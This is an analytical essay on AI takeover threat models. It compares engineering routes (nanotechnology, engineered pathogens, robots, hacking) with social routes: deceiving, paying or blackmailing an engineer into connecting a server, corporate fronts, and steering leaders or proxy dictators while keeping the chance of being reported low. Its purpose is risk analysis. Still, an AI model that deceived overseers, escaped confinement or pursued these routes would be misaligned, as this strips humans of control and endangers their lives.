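# Do AI takeover arguments require superhuman social skill, or only superhuman engineering?

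## What would it mean for a takeover argument to need social skill?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Most writing on the subject concerns misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. The change need not be quick. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) argues that the conventional picture of catastrophe as one abrupt, decisive event leaves out accumulative risk, which reaches catastrophe by a different causal path. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reserves "takeover" for cases where AI systems actively seize power. The definition above also covers a slow transfer of authority that people accept step by step but would reject if they saw the whole.

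Bales separates several things that people might lose. Under domination, someone holds illegitimate power over them. Under incapacitation, they can no longer build decent day-to-day lives. Under disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. Takeover is mainly disenfranchisement, so people could in principle have food, houses and jobs and still have lost that influence.

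Bales sets out the usual argument for expecting AI systems to seek power, which rests on two claims. First, some systems will choose actions because those actions promote a goal, either because developers build them that way or because training happens to produce that behavior. Second, certain things, such as money, computing power and energy, help with almost any goal. So a system built to trade shares and a system built to prove theorems would both have some reason to acquire them, even if nobody designed either to seek power. Writers on AI risk call this instrumental convergence. The argument is conditional, and Bales himself guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. The dispute about social skill arises only if we grant that an AI system has a motive to seek power, and it is about how the system could do so.

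### Power over nature and power over people

In his 1938 chapter *The Forms of Power*, Bertrand Russell defined power as the production of intended effects, and separated power over human beings from power over dead matter and non-human life. A householder who pumps out a flooded cellar has power over dead matter and doesn't need the neighbours to agree. A head teacher who gets thirty parents to give up a Saturday for the school fair has power over people, because the result depends on the parents' agreement.

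Money is a mixed case because it can buy a pump and also pay someone to run it. It has physical effects only because other people accept it, but buying something in a shop takes no special skill at persuasion. A takeover plan can therefore depend on people at some point without requiring unusual social skill.

The two kinds of power, over nature and over people, also convert into each other. Russell (1938), in *Power*, compared power to energy, which continually passes from one form to another. He listed several ways of acting on an individual: direct physical force, as in imprisonment or killing; rewards and punishments; and influence on opinion. A jailer with a good lock relies on physical force and does not have to convince anybody. Better locks or weapons are gains in power over nature that also give power over people, without any need to change their opinions.

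Bales draws a related distinction between "power-to", the capacity to do a broad range of things, and "power-over", the capacity to get others to do what they otherwise would not. Instrumental convergence is a claim about power-to. Someone can gain power-to without making anyone else worse off. For example, a researcher who cures a cancer becomes rich and leaves patients better off. So a takeover argument needs an account of how humans come to lose, as well as evidence that AI systems will become very capable of getting things done. Bales suggests that the systems might take resources that people need, remake the world so that it suits people less, or control people directly, to use their labour or to stop them interfering.

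On an engineering route to AI takeover, the decisive steps are technical, such as new weapons, self-copying machines or hacking. On a social route, the decisive steps change what people choose, through persuasion, deception, payment or threats. On a handover route, people and firms give AI systems authority because they benefit from doing so, without anyone tricking or forcing them. Whether a purely social route exists is an open question even among people who take the danger seriously. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, includes the question of whether a national AI project could win a decisive advantage over its rivals through propaganda and "super-persuasion" alone, without presuming an answer.

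### Bostrom's six superpowers

The best-known list of abilities that might matter is the six "cognitive superpowers" in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The table's descriptions of their uses roughly follow *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter. The last column, which is not Bostrom's, sorts the six by whether they work on people or on things.

| Superpower | Use in a takeover | Kind |
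|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising the system's own intelligence | Technical |
| Technology research | Military force, surveillance, space transport | Technical |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control | Technical |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, gaining support, steering what people and organisations do | Social |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals, overcoming opposition | Mixed |
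| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover | Mixed |

Some of these placements are debatable. Hacking is technical when the attacker exploits a software flaw and social when the attacker persuades an employee to reveal a password. Strategizing against opponents requires predicting what they will do, which is a different skill from persuading them. Economic productivity is mixed for the same reason that money is. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman instead group hacking, technology research and economic productivity as the work of engineers, scientists and middle managers. They expect superior intelligence to bring smaller gains in the work of leaders than in this work.

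One ability can also substitute for another. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* points out that ample funds and merely human persuasion could probably achieve much of what superhuman persuasion would, and that hacking or productive work could supply the funds. Intelligence amplification is the extreme case, since Bostrom argues that a system good enough at improving itself could build any other abilities it lacked, including social ones. On that view, a takeover might start without any social skill and involve a great deal of it near the end.

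Superhuman engineering ability may not be able to exist on its own. Bostrom imagines a specialist AI that designs molecular machinery and is poor at everything else. But he adds that real engineering involves interpreting what users want, procuring materials and coping with unexpected faults, so a system that excels at technology research might need a broad range of other abilities too. If he is right, an AI with superhuman engineering and no social ability at all may never exist. But dealing competently with a supplier takes far less social skill than persuading a government to surrender, and an AI's need for the first ability is no reason to think it would also have the second.

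### Routes and steps

A route to takeover is a chain of steps, each of which needs some ability. A route works only if every step succeeds, but a takeover needs only one working route. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the standard terms. In a conjunctive model, the disaster requires several conditions together, so it can be no more probable than the least probable condition. If any one condition is enough, the model is disjunctive, and the disaster is at least as probable as the most probable condition.

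Both forms of argument appear in the literature. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) describes a sequence in which an AI far beyond human ability gains a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination, and then uses it to cause a catastrophe. Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) instead emphasises that there are several pathways, each sufficient by itself, so blocking one is not enough.

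The overall case for takeover risk therefore needs social skill only if every route likely enough to matter includes a step that needs it. One credible route without such a step is enough to show that social skill isn't necessary, whereas showing that it is necessary means going through all the routes and establishing that each either includes such a step or is too improbable to matter.

*Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala 2018) lists components that can be combined into takeover routes. Social manipulation appears twice, once among the "crucial capabilities" that could do great damage and once among the ways an AI might escape confinement. But an AI could also do its damage through cyberwarfare or biological warfare, and it could get free through a technical weakness or because its owners released it for profit. Since these components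 can form a route without social manipulation, a takeover argument doesn't logically require social skill. However, the lists don't include probabilities, and a route without social manipulation may almost never work.

A technical route to takeover can depend heavily on a single social step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineering route has four steps, with chances of 50%, 80%, 50% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. The route then has a 10% chance of success. The 80% step is finding a person to do some physical task. If the AI could do without that person, the route's chance would rise to 12.5%. If it could find nobody and had no substitute, the chance would fall to zero, however good the engineering in the other three steps.

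Now take three routes, one engineering, one social and one handover, and give each a 10% chance of success. These numbers are also invented and stand for nobody's estimate. If the routes are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

Without the social route, the figure falls by 8.1 points to 1 − 0.9² = 19%. The drop is less than 10 points because in 1.9% of cases the social route and at least one other would both have succeeded. If a sceptic were completely right about persuasion, the risk in this example would be about three tenths lower. The same arithmetic determines how much a defence against one route is worth.

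However, independence is a poor assumption, because every route on the list requires a capable misaligned AI, and anything that makes such an AI more likely makes every route more likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance that such a system comes to exist, that each route then has an independent 50% chance of working, and that otherwise none works. Each route still has a 10% chance overall. But the chance that at least one works is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5³) = 17.5%, or 0.2 × (1 − 0.5²) = 15% without the social route. Removing the social route lowers the total by only 2.5 points, because in most cases where it would have worked, another route would have worked too. If the routes always succeeded or failed together, the total would be 10% with or without it.

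Correlation can also be negative. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) remarks that some risks of AI catastrophe may be anti-correlated, since learning that takeover by misaligned AI is unrealistic might raise the probability that people misuse AI catastrophically, perhaps because they would feel freer to build and deploy it. If no two of the three invented routes could succeed in the same world, their chances would add up to 30%, or 20% without the social route.

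A long list of takeover routes is also weak evidence that the total probability is high. Sotala turned to disjunctive reasoning partly to answer critics who complained, correctly in his view, that takeover stories carry too many burdensome details. Each added detail makes a single story less likely, and a range of alternatives makes up for it. But the total depends heavily on the probability assigned to each route. If twenty independent routes each have a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 33%; at 0.5% each, it is under 10%. Hardly anyone can tell a 2% chance from a 0.5% chance when the event has never happened, and few people like to write down zero. Long lists also tend to count one idea several times. Robbing a bank by computer and robbing a currency exchange by computer look like two routes, but they would mostly fail for the same reason. A reader therefore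 learns more from one well-examined route than from twenty sketched ones.

### Three standards of ability

Social skill and engineering skill also come in degrees, and much of the disagreement about takeover comes from people using these terms for different levels of skill.

The lowest standard is ordinary human ability, which can be enough to cause enormous harm in the right position. Sotala observes that whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war without superhuman intelligence. Starting a war is not the same as gaining lasting control, but Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI systems of roughly human ability could take control if there were enough of them.

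The next property is being better at a task than the best individual human, which is the ordinary meaning of "superhuman". This property is weaker than it sounds. Barak and Edelman note that a $10 calculator can do sums that no living person can. Calculators have not caused people to lose power, partly because anyone can have one.

The highest standard is to be more capable than organised humanity with its tools. Barak and Edelman consider this the relevant comparison. They think an AI with long-term plans would face people with their own powerful AI tools for coding, design and security, and would not have an insurmountable advantage over them. Their comparison depends on those tools continuing to work for people, and Karnofsky's essay considers the case in which the tools coordinate with the attacking AI.

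Bostrom sets different standards for different superpowers. He counts intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity as superpowers only if the system substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. For strategizing, hacking and social manipulation, he compares the system with particular opponents, such as strategic rivals, computer security experts or the people it wants to influence. (*Superintelligence 8* applies the civilisation-wide standard to all six, which makes the standard for social manipulation look higher than it is in the book.) Even in technology, an attacker may not have to meet the civilisation-wide standard. Sotala points out that how much skill in biological warfare would pose a major risk depends on the world's defences, which can be much weaker than the best that science could provide.

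A single route to takeover can require different levels of skill at different steps. In a scenario that Bostrom takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI designs proteins that assemble into a primitive nanotechnology, and uses payment or deception to get one person to mix the contents of vials that arrive by post. The design work would have to surpass anything the world's laboratories can do, but an ordinary swindler could do the persuading.

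## How could an AI take over by engineering alone?

The scenario with the mailed proteins comes from *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a book chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on misaligned AI. His argument has four steps. First, the AI designs the proteins by computation. Second, commercial laboratories make the proteins and the recruited helper mixes them, which produces a simple machine. Third, that machine builds a better one, which builds a better one still, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build products, including copies of themselves, by placing molecules precisely. Fourth, the AI uses these machines before anyone can respond.

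Yudkowsky guessed that the whole sequence might take about a week. The AI would aim for what he called rapid infrastructure, a means of changing the physical world on a large scale without waiting for human labour. If an AI thinks a million times faster than a person, one week gives it more than 19,000 years of thinking time, and human builders would seem almost motionless to it. Once the AI has its own infrastructure, it no longer needs anyone's consent. Yudkowsky wrote that such an AI need not bother with robot armies, blackmail or subtle economic coercion. Social skill might help it through the second link, but would be of little use after that.

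Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes one form the last step could take in his essay on artificial general intelligence, *AGI Ruin* (2022). In this scenario, the AI's machines are about the size of bacteria and made of diamond-like material. They copy themselves using sunlight and the elements in air, spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bodies unnoticed and kill everyone at the same moment. Nobody would learn of the attack in time to fight or bargain.

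Yudkowsky changed the weapon in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. Its middle section is a story about Sable, an AI belonging to a fictional company called Galvanic. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, a hostile review, Sable destroys humanity with an engineered form of cancer, and AI researchers are the first targets. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the makers of a video version, explains that the book's pandemic comes in several waves and that Sable can reason in strings of numbers instead of words. Yudkowsky and Soares still include tiny machines in their argument. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the book's website, treats biotechnology and nanotechnology as a single range and uses living organisms as a guide to what a more advanced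 science could build.

### A lower bound, and a threshold in science

Yudkowsky calls the story in *AGI Ruin* his "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone. He thinks existing analysis of nanotechnology has established a minimum for what physics allows, and that this minimum would be enough to kill everyone. He also thinks a far more capable mind would find plans he cannot think of, so its real plan would work at least as well as his. Similarly, a weak chess player can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict a single move.

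This is why he doesn't offer the story as a forecast. In the 2008 chapter he suggested a few ways an AI might go faster, then said he didn't know and wasn't smart enough to know. Reviewers find the same caveat in the book. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that Yudkowsky and Soares present the Sable story as just an example, and AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) says the one "easy call" they claim to make is that humanity loses control.

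However, this plan sets a lower bound only if it would work, which requires that machines of this kind can exist and that enough thinking could produce them in time. Otherwise, the argument rests on the general claim that a much smarter system would find some way to win, which may be true but which nobody can check step by step.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, makes the general claim without specifying a weapon. In a 2023 summary of the case for worry, he puts the danger threshold at "STEM-level" AI (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). One of his examples is an AI that can match smart humans across all the scientific work in a particular hard science. He wanted a more specific threshold than "general intelligence" because some people would already have applied that term to GPT-4, then the leading language model.

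Bensinger chose science because he thinks general intelligence gets most of its power there. He also thinks that having all the sciences at once is worth more than the sum of their separate effects. He expects AI systems to pass human scientists soon after reaching their level, partly because evolution never selected human brains for physics or advanced mathematics. People can also hold only a few items in mind at once, and they can't speed up their thinking by buying more hardware. He thinks an AI's advantage in any one of these areas could be enough. He expects such systems to be good at other things too, but his argument doesn't depend on their social or political ability, because an actor far enough ahead in technology would not need to win anyone over.

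Bensinger draws a comparison with the board game Go, where AI programs went from losing to professionals to being unbeatable within about a year. Critics answer that Go is a poor model of science. A Go program has the whole board and the rules available, and can play millions of games against itself. An AI scientist cannot learn how the physical world behaves through self-play, and may have to wait for experiments to finish. Reaching Bensinger's threshold is therefore dangerous only if great scientific ability leads to working technology fairly quickly. The nanotechnology debate is the most detailed test of that assumption.

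### Drexler's machines and Smalley's fingers

The engineer Eric Drexler made the case for molecular nanotechnology in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986) and in a doctoral thesis of 1991. Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients in a liquid or gas, where they collide at random. Drexler proposed building them as a factory would, with tiny arms, belts and gears that carry each reactive piece to the right place and press it into position. A natural example is the ribosome, the part of a living cell that assembles proteins according to genetic instructions. Drexler's machines would be stiffer than anything in a cell and could work without water. Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes the hoped-for result as a machine, possibly small enough for a desktop, that would turn simple feedstock such as natural gas or propane into large, atomically precise products.

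The idea matters for a takeover because the machines would copy themselves. That would answer one objection to Yudkowsky's chain, which is that laboratories post only tiny amounts of protein, far too little to fight an army with. Suppose one machine weighs a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, and that it and all its copies copy themselves once an hour. (The hour is an invented figure.) After 50 hours there would be about a kilogram of machines, and ten hours later more than a tonne, as long as energy and raw materials held out. If a self-copying machine that can live outside the laboratory is possible at all, the amount in the post hardly matters, and the takeover depends on getting the first machine.

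Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that nobody would ever build a machine that assembles things atom by atom. He said such a machine would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms around a reaction site, but there wouldn't be room for them because the fingers are also made of atoms ("fat fingers"). The fingers would also bond to the atom they were carrying and fail to release it ("sticky fingers").

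Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes have none, yet they bring reactive molecules together in the right position. *Grey goo is unlikely*, an online essay that is itself sceptical of tiny self-copying machines, mentions the view that Smalley had made up an unworkable design and then argued against it. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley argued instead that machines resembling enzymes would have to work in water and could make only what is stable there, which rules out much of what Drexler wanted to build. If the machines didn't resemble enzymes, he argued, something else would have to guide the reaction, because pushing two molecules together is not enough. Drexler answered that positioning devices in a dry environment could guide it. By then, the dispute was about particular tools and surfaces, and only calculation and experiment could settle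 it.

### The experimental record on diamond

*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal, reviews what came of the Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s. Its members planned to place atoms on diamond with a mechanical tool, then assemble complex structures, then run many such processes in parallel, and finally build a nanofactory that could copy itself. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

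As far as titotal could tell, everything on the project's publication list was theoretical or computational. One representative paper simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool brought the pair down easily, but when it withdrew, pulling the pair off again took less energy than leaving it behind. In the simulation, a tool with a germanium tip failed to deposit the pair four times out of five, and one with a silicon tip failed every time. The tools would also tend to fuse with one another on contact. This sticking is the problem Smalley called "sticky fingers", although the tool looked nothing like a hand. A later paper reported that the germanium tool worked every time. titotal doubted this result, but a reader of the review suggested an explanation for it, so the calculations don't settle whether the tool would work.

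Only one experimental group joined the project, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, and it abandoned diamond after ten months. The difficulty, which the theorists hadn't had to face, was that atoms on the relevant diamond surface are extremely hard to image, and without an image nobody can tell whether an atom has landed where it should. The group switched to silicon and built a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without depositing a single pair of carbon atoms on diamond. titotal guessed that, at the current rate of research, Drexler's kind of nanotechnology was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all.

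The project was small and short of money, so its failure is weak evidence about what a large, well-funded effort could do. A reader of the review also objected that it mostly assesses near-term human research, whereas Yudkowsky's scenario assumes a mind far beyond ours. titotal did discuss AI, but limited the main analysis to the following decade or so and to a world without runaway self-improvement. But Yudkowsky chose nanotechnology as his example because he thought the groundwork was solid. That groundwork consists largely of calculations that nobody has confirmed by building anything, so calling the scenario a lower bound claims too much.

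Some sceptics think even a superintelligence could not design microscopic robots vastly more capable than living cells. *Will nanotech biotech be what leads to AI doom* includes the argument that cells are already close to the physical limits on energy efficiency and information storage. *Grey goo is unlikely* points out that a shortage of rare materials would limit machines built from them, just as a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria.

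The usual reply is that evolution works by small changes, each of which has to be useful, so it never reaches many good designs. Human engineers have built jet engines and computer chips, neither of which occurs in nature. I expect both sides are partly right, but the sceptics' argument reduces the danger less than it seems to, because ordinary bacteria keep within all the limits sceptics describe and some of them still kill people.

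### Design without experiment

The first step in Yudkowsky's scenario requires an AI to design something by calculation that works when a laboratory makes it. Chemists can write down the equations that govern molecules but can't solve them exactly for anything large, so they use approximations. With one common method, the computing required grows as the cube of the number of atoms, so ten times as many atoms take a thousand times as much computing. With some of the most accurate methods, it grows as the seventh power, so ten times as many atoms take ten million times as much. titotal notes that high-quality simulations can already occupy a supercomputing cluster for days or weeks.

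Yudkowsky's supporters have a good precedent for doubting that this barrier will hold. Proteins are long chains that fold into complicated shapes, and predicting the shape from the chain was a famous unsolved problem. Dill and MacCallum, in *The Protein-Folding Problem, 50 Years On*, reported only a few cases in which detailed physical simulation had folded small proteins accurately. In 2020, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaFold system predicted protein structures with an accuracy that The Roots of Progress' *What is the "protein folding problem"?* called unprecedented. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky recalls critics who asked how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized computers, and says this objection is less common now.

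AlphaFold predicts protein structures by learning from a very large collection of structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, not by solving the equations faster. This precedent shows that a calculation that looks hopeless can have a substitute that needs little computation, but the substitute depended on that data. No comparable collection exists for artificial machines that nobody has ever built. The precedent therefore supports the early part of Yudkowsky's chain, which uses proteins, more than the later part, which no longer does.

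Predicting a shape is also easier than designing a set of parts that do a job together, though designers have made progress on that too. According to Wolfram (2025), a software company's account of the field, the biochemist David Baker's group used a computer in 2021 to turn random sequences into plausible new proteins, repeating the process 2,000 times. The group then had to make 129 of the designs to find out how they behaved.

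The need for trial and error is the harder limit to get around. Experiments fail for reasons the model leaves out, such as a contaminated sample or a surface that doesn't show up under the microscope. Yudkowsky's argument depends on an AI that can cope with this. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that a million failed attempts at nanotechnology would cost too much, so a system able to build it must apply what it has learned to problems far from its training. He also argues that people learn much less from each observation than they could. In principle, 20 perfectly chosen yes-or-no experiments can pick out one hypothesis from about a million.

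But those 20 experiments may have to happen one after another. The book's website suggests that a superintelligence could think at least 10,000 times faster than people do. If a ten-year project consists of eight years of thinking and two years of waiting for experiments, that speed would cut the thinking to about seven hours, but the project would still take two years. With two years of thinking and eight of waiting, it would take eight years. Running many experiments in parallel helps when the AI can list in advance everything it wants to try, but not when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Fifty week-long experiments that must be done in order take almost a year, however many laboratories the AI has.

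An AI could reduce the number of rounds by planning them better, but nobody knows by how much. titotal accepts that a huge automated laboratory might remove some of the delays, but points out that someone would first have to build it without nanotechnology. A reader replied that an AI that could stay hidden could tolerate weeks or even months of simulation. That is a fair answer for computing, which leaves few traces, but a weaker one for physical work, where equipment has to be delivered and repaired, and every delivery is another chance for someone to notice.

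Manufacturing also causes delays. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. Some of that time went on budgets, politics and safety, which an AI could ignore, but much of it went on tools, materials and the practical knowledge that workers gain only by making things. Yudkowsky's scenario avoids this problem by starting from biology, since cells are nanomachines that already copy themselves without a factory. Researchers have made progress in this direction by folding DNA into tiny devices, and one team used such a device against tumours in mice. The step from biological machines to dry, rigid ones remains unexplained. titotal asks how a machine made of soft biological parts would stop two diamond tools from sticking together, and the published versions of the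 scenario don't include an answer.

The first two links therefore look much stronger than they did in 2008, and the third is still mostly conjecture. The fourth, acting before anyone can respond, depends on the third, because people would have time to discover a project that takes years. titotal thinks humanity would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping an attempt at nanotechnology if anyone looked for one.

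### Weapons that need no nanotechnology

Readers of titotal's review disagreed about what to conclude if the diamond machines turn out to be impossible. One compared this to a passenger who keeps warning that a ship's boilers will explode and, when an expert declares them sound, says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The ship may still sink, but the passenger's warnings deserve a little less trust. Another replied that the real warning had always been about a saboteur on board, and that the boilers were only one example of what he might do. The first reader's argument is stronger. People who warn of an AI takeover presumably offer their clearest examples, so each one that fails should weaken their case somewhat. Slow, uncertain experiments would also hamper almost any other new weapon.

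Some people who share Yudkowsky's concern would prefer to leave nanotechnology out of the argument. *For FAI* describes self-copying nanomachines as less likely than superhuman AI, and expresses concern that including them harms AI researchers' credibility for no benefit. The alternatives need less new science, but each also achieves less.

Engineered disease is the nearest substitute for nanomachines, and one reader of titotal's review thought that highly engineered bacteria could do everything nanomachines do in the scenario. A pathogen copies itself, needs no factory and relies on existing science. It could kill enormous numbers of people and leave governments unable to organise a defence. It would probably not kill everyone, since people would notice the outbreak and isolate themselves, and it would give an AI no means of holding territory or finding survivors. It would also kill the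 people who run power stations and make chips. Disease alone could therefore end human control without giving lasting control to an AI that still depended on those people.

Unlike a disease, robot forces could guard data centres, occupy ground and do repairs. Karnofsky imagines AI systems that secure some property against shutdown and then set up robots to manufacture military equipment. The fifteen years the F-35 took are a serious objection here, because factories are large, slow to build and easy to bomb. The plan is much more plausible if people have already built the robots for their own purposes and the AI only has to take them over. But then the engineering route depends on people having already handed over a good deal.

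Hacking is the quickest of the three, and it needs no laboratory. An AI that broke into enough computers could steal money, copy itself widely, cut communications and disable weapons that depend on software. It could also use the stolen computers to build a more capable successor, which Yudkowsky also lists as a danger in *AGI Ruin*. But people would still be alive and have physical possession of the machines, so they could disconnect equipment, switch off power and rebuild. An AI that shut down the electricity grid to stop them would also shut down much of its own hardware. This would change if networked robots already ran the power stations and factories, because whoever controlled the robots' software would also control the labour.

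## How could an AI take over through persuasion and threats?

People who can reach the power switch could still shut down an AI that relies only on hacking or weapons. An AI could use social means to get those people to leave it running or even work for it. It could persuade them honestly, deceive them, coerce them, or pay them for work without revealing its purpose.

Suppose an AI is trying to get an engineer at a data centre to connect an isolated server to the internet. It could give her true reasons, lie about what the connection is for, pay her through a company she has never heard of, or threaten to publish her medical records. For any of these, it needs a way to reach her and some knowledge of what she wants, believes or fears.

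### Four ways to influence one person

Honest persuasion also requires true reasons that appeal to the engineer, and a record that makes her believe them. An AI can build that record by being useful. Sotala imagines an AI that officially only advises a corporation but has never been wrong, so nobody will risk their job by going against it. His book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018; Polish version, *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, 2024) cites the remark that officials often follow procedures to the letter so that nobody can blame them for a mistake. Officials could protect themselves in the same way by obeying an AI.

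Honest persuasion fails when the truth would put the target off. Most engineers, for example, wouldn't connect the server if they knew that the AI meant to escape. But some people want more intelligent machines to replace humanity, as Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) note in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. An AI could recruit them without lying.

Deception removes that limit, but whether it works depends on what the target can check. Bengio and colleagues call it a crucial ability for a misaligned AI, because operators who learned its goals would have good reason to shut it down. To deceive the engineer, the AI has to know what she can look up and whom she might ask, and its story has to match what she would find. A log file or a call to a colleague can expose the lie, and the AI then loses the credibility it would need to try again. Bengio and colleagues also warn that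 developers who catch deceptive systems without removing the underlying goals may end up selecting for systems that hide better.

An AI that pays an engineer needs to convince her of very little. It does need money, which Bengio and colleagues suggest it could steal from cryptocurrency wallets, and a legal front. Sotala describes how a person might create such a front under US law by registering a limited liability company, signing an agreement that puts an AI in charge of it, and withdrawing. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, whom Sotala cites, argues that such a company could rent property, sign contracts and open bank accounts. The AI could then divide a job among contractors so that none of them knows its purpose. But payment works badly when the task itself looks suspicious. A courier will carry a sealed box for an unknown client, whereas an engineer offered money to bypass her employer's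 security will suspect a crime, and may sell the story to journalists even if she takes the money.

To coerce an engineer, an AI must threaten something she fears, be able to carry out the threat, and convince her that it won't if she complies. It can get secrets for blackmail by hacking. But even a victim who gives in learns that somebody hostile is out there, and some victims go to the police.

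An AI could also threaten a government. Sotala argues that an AI too weak to conquer the world could still use limited attacks to extort resources, if it had some protection against retaliation. It might be impossible to trace, have human allies who shield it, or control an organisation that nobody can attack without enormous harm to bystanders. Whether a threat is credible also depends on the weapon. For example, a government might reasonably doubt that an AI still dependent on human workers would start a pandemic.

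Sotala takes from the researcher Carl Shulman a simple rule for when a rational AI would turn hostile. Let P be the chance of success that the AI gives itself, and U the value it places on an outcome. It attacks if

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation).

As an illustration, if the AI values success at 1, failure at 0 and continued cooperation at 0.4, it will attack only if it thinks its chance of success is above 40%. If it learns that its developers will replace it next month, cooperation may be worth only 0.05 to it, and a 6% chance is enough. Some threats may therefore come from AIs that are unlikely to succeed but have little to lose. Most of their attempts would fail, and each failure would put people on their guard, but a few could do great damage first.

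### Millions of people or a handful

An AI trying to persuade the public would compete with political parties, newspapers, relatives and other AI systems. In an election with 100 million voters and a two-point margin, just over a million people would have to switch sides to change the result. An AI could hold a separate conversation with each of them, which no human campaign can afford. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes persuasion as a profitable use of AI that is easy to train for, so companies may also build the necessary skills for ordinary commercial reasons.

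Sotala cites a study in which software judged people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" more accurately than their friends did. But software that can judge a voter's personality can't necessarily change her vote. Press reports in 2016 and 2017 credited the marketing firm Cambridge Analytica with an important role in Donald Trump's election and the Brexit referendum, but Sotala treats that claim as unproven. Even if an AI's campaign put somebody in office, the AI would gain nothing until that person acted.

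Going straight to the people in office can be much easier. Bengio and colleagues point out that in a strongly hierarchical government or company, an AI only needs to influence the leaders, because they influence everyone below them. It might offer a dictator new technology or political advantages in return for help. Sotala's nuclear arsenal is the extreme case, because an AI might need to persuade only one head of state.

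Approaching fewer people also leaves fewer chances for a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each person the AI approaches has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is about 60% with ten people (0.95¹⁰) and under 8% with fifty. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the AI could lower the risk per person by building trust for a long time before asking for anything. They also suggest that it could nudge someone who is already hesitating between two choices, and a minister nudged in this way would have nothing to report.

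However, an AI that tries and fails to persuade or threaten a leader alerts the person best able to respond. Leaders also depend on other people to carry out their orders. A president who told the army to hand its weapons to an AI would face opposition from generals, judges and legislators, and might be removed from office. Gaining control of a few people therefore works best where few others can check them. Bengio, in an earlier work that the 2025 paper cites, argued that autocracies are more likely to make mistakes that favour a rogue AI.

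A persuasive AI might push for more concentrated power for this reason, along with more data centres, less regulation of AI and faster progress in robotics. These requests wouldn't reveal its aims, because plenty of people already make them for their own reasons.

### Backing several would-be dictators

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay from 2026, argues that an AI could capture a state with little more than human ability. The author reasons that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took over states with human abilities, so a superintelligent AI should be able to pick several ambitious people as proxies, help them, and concentrate on those who make progress. The author was responding to a friend who thinks power is mostly an efficient market, in which other people quickly close off any easy way to gain it.

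The author offers this as a lower bound, as Yudkowsky does with nanotechnology, and expects an AI to find much faster paths. This bound is firmer than Yudkowsky's in one respect, because people have seized states before, while nobody has built the diamond machines he describes.

We don't know how often such attempts work, because we remember the few people who succeeded and forget the many who tried and failed. The author accepts that most attempts fail but argues that success isn't pure luck, because a conscious, calculating desire for power is far more common among dictators than among other people. This inference is weak, because buying lottery tickets is also far more common among lottery winners than among other people, even though winning is pure luck.

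Using many proxies is a better answer to the problem of luck. If each proxy had an independent 1% chance of taking over a state, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeded would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 0.1% each, it would be under 10%. (These figures are also invented.) But the proxies' chances are not independent, because nearly all of them would fail in a stable period. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opening. One reply is that an AI can also wait for an opening, and that AI will probably cause crises itself, for instance through unemployment. But an AI whose developers replace it every few months can't wait long, unless its successors share its goals.

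More proxies also mean more people who might expose the scheme. If each had a 1% chance of doing so, a hundred would give a 63% chance of exposure. The AI would be harder to catch if politicians of every party already used it for speeches and strategy, because helping the one it favoured would then look like ordinary service.

Dictators also had to keep armies, parties and officials on their side. The author replies that they still had enough power to order any infrastructure their military needed, and Stalin did get an atomic bomb. This is a good answer for the early stages, because an AI would want its proxy to build power stations, data centres and robot factories, and the proxy's supporters would probably want those too. The AI would meet serious resistance only when it asked for something the supporters hated, and by then it might have robots to do the work.

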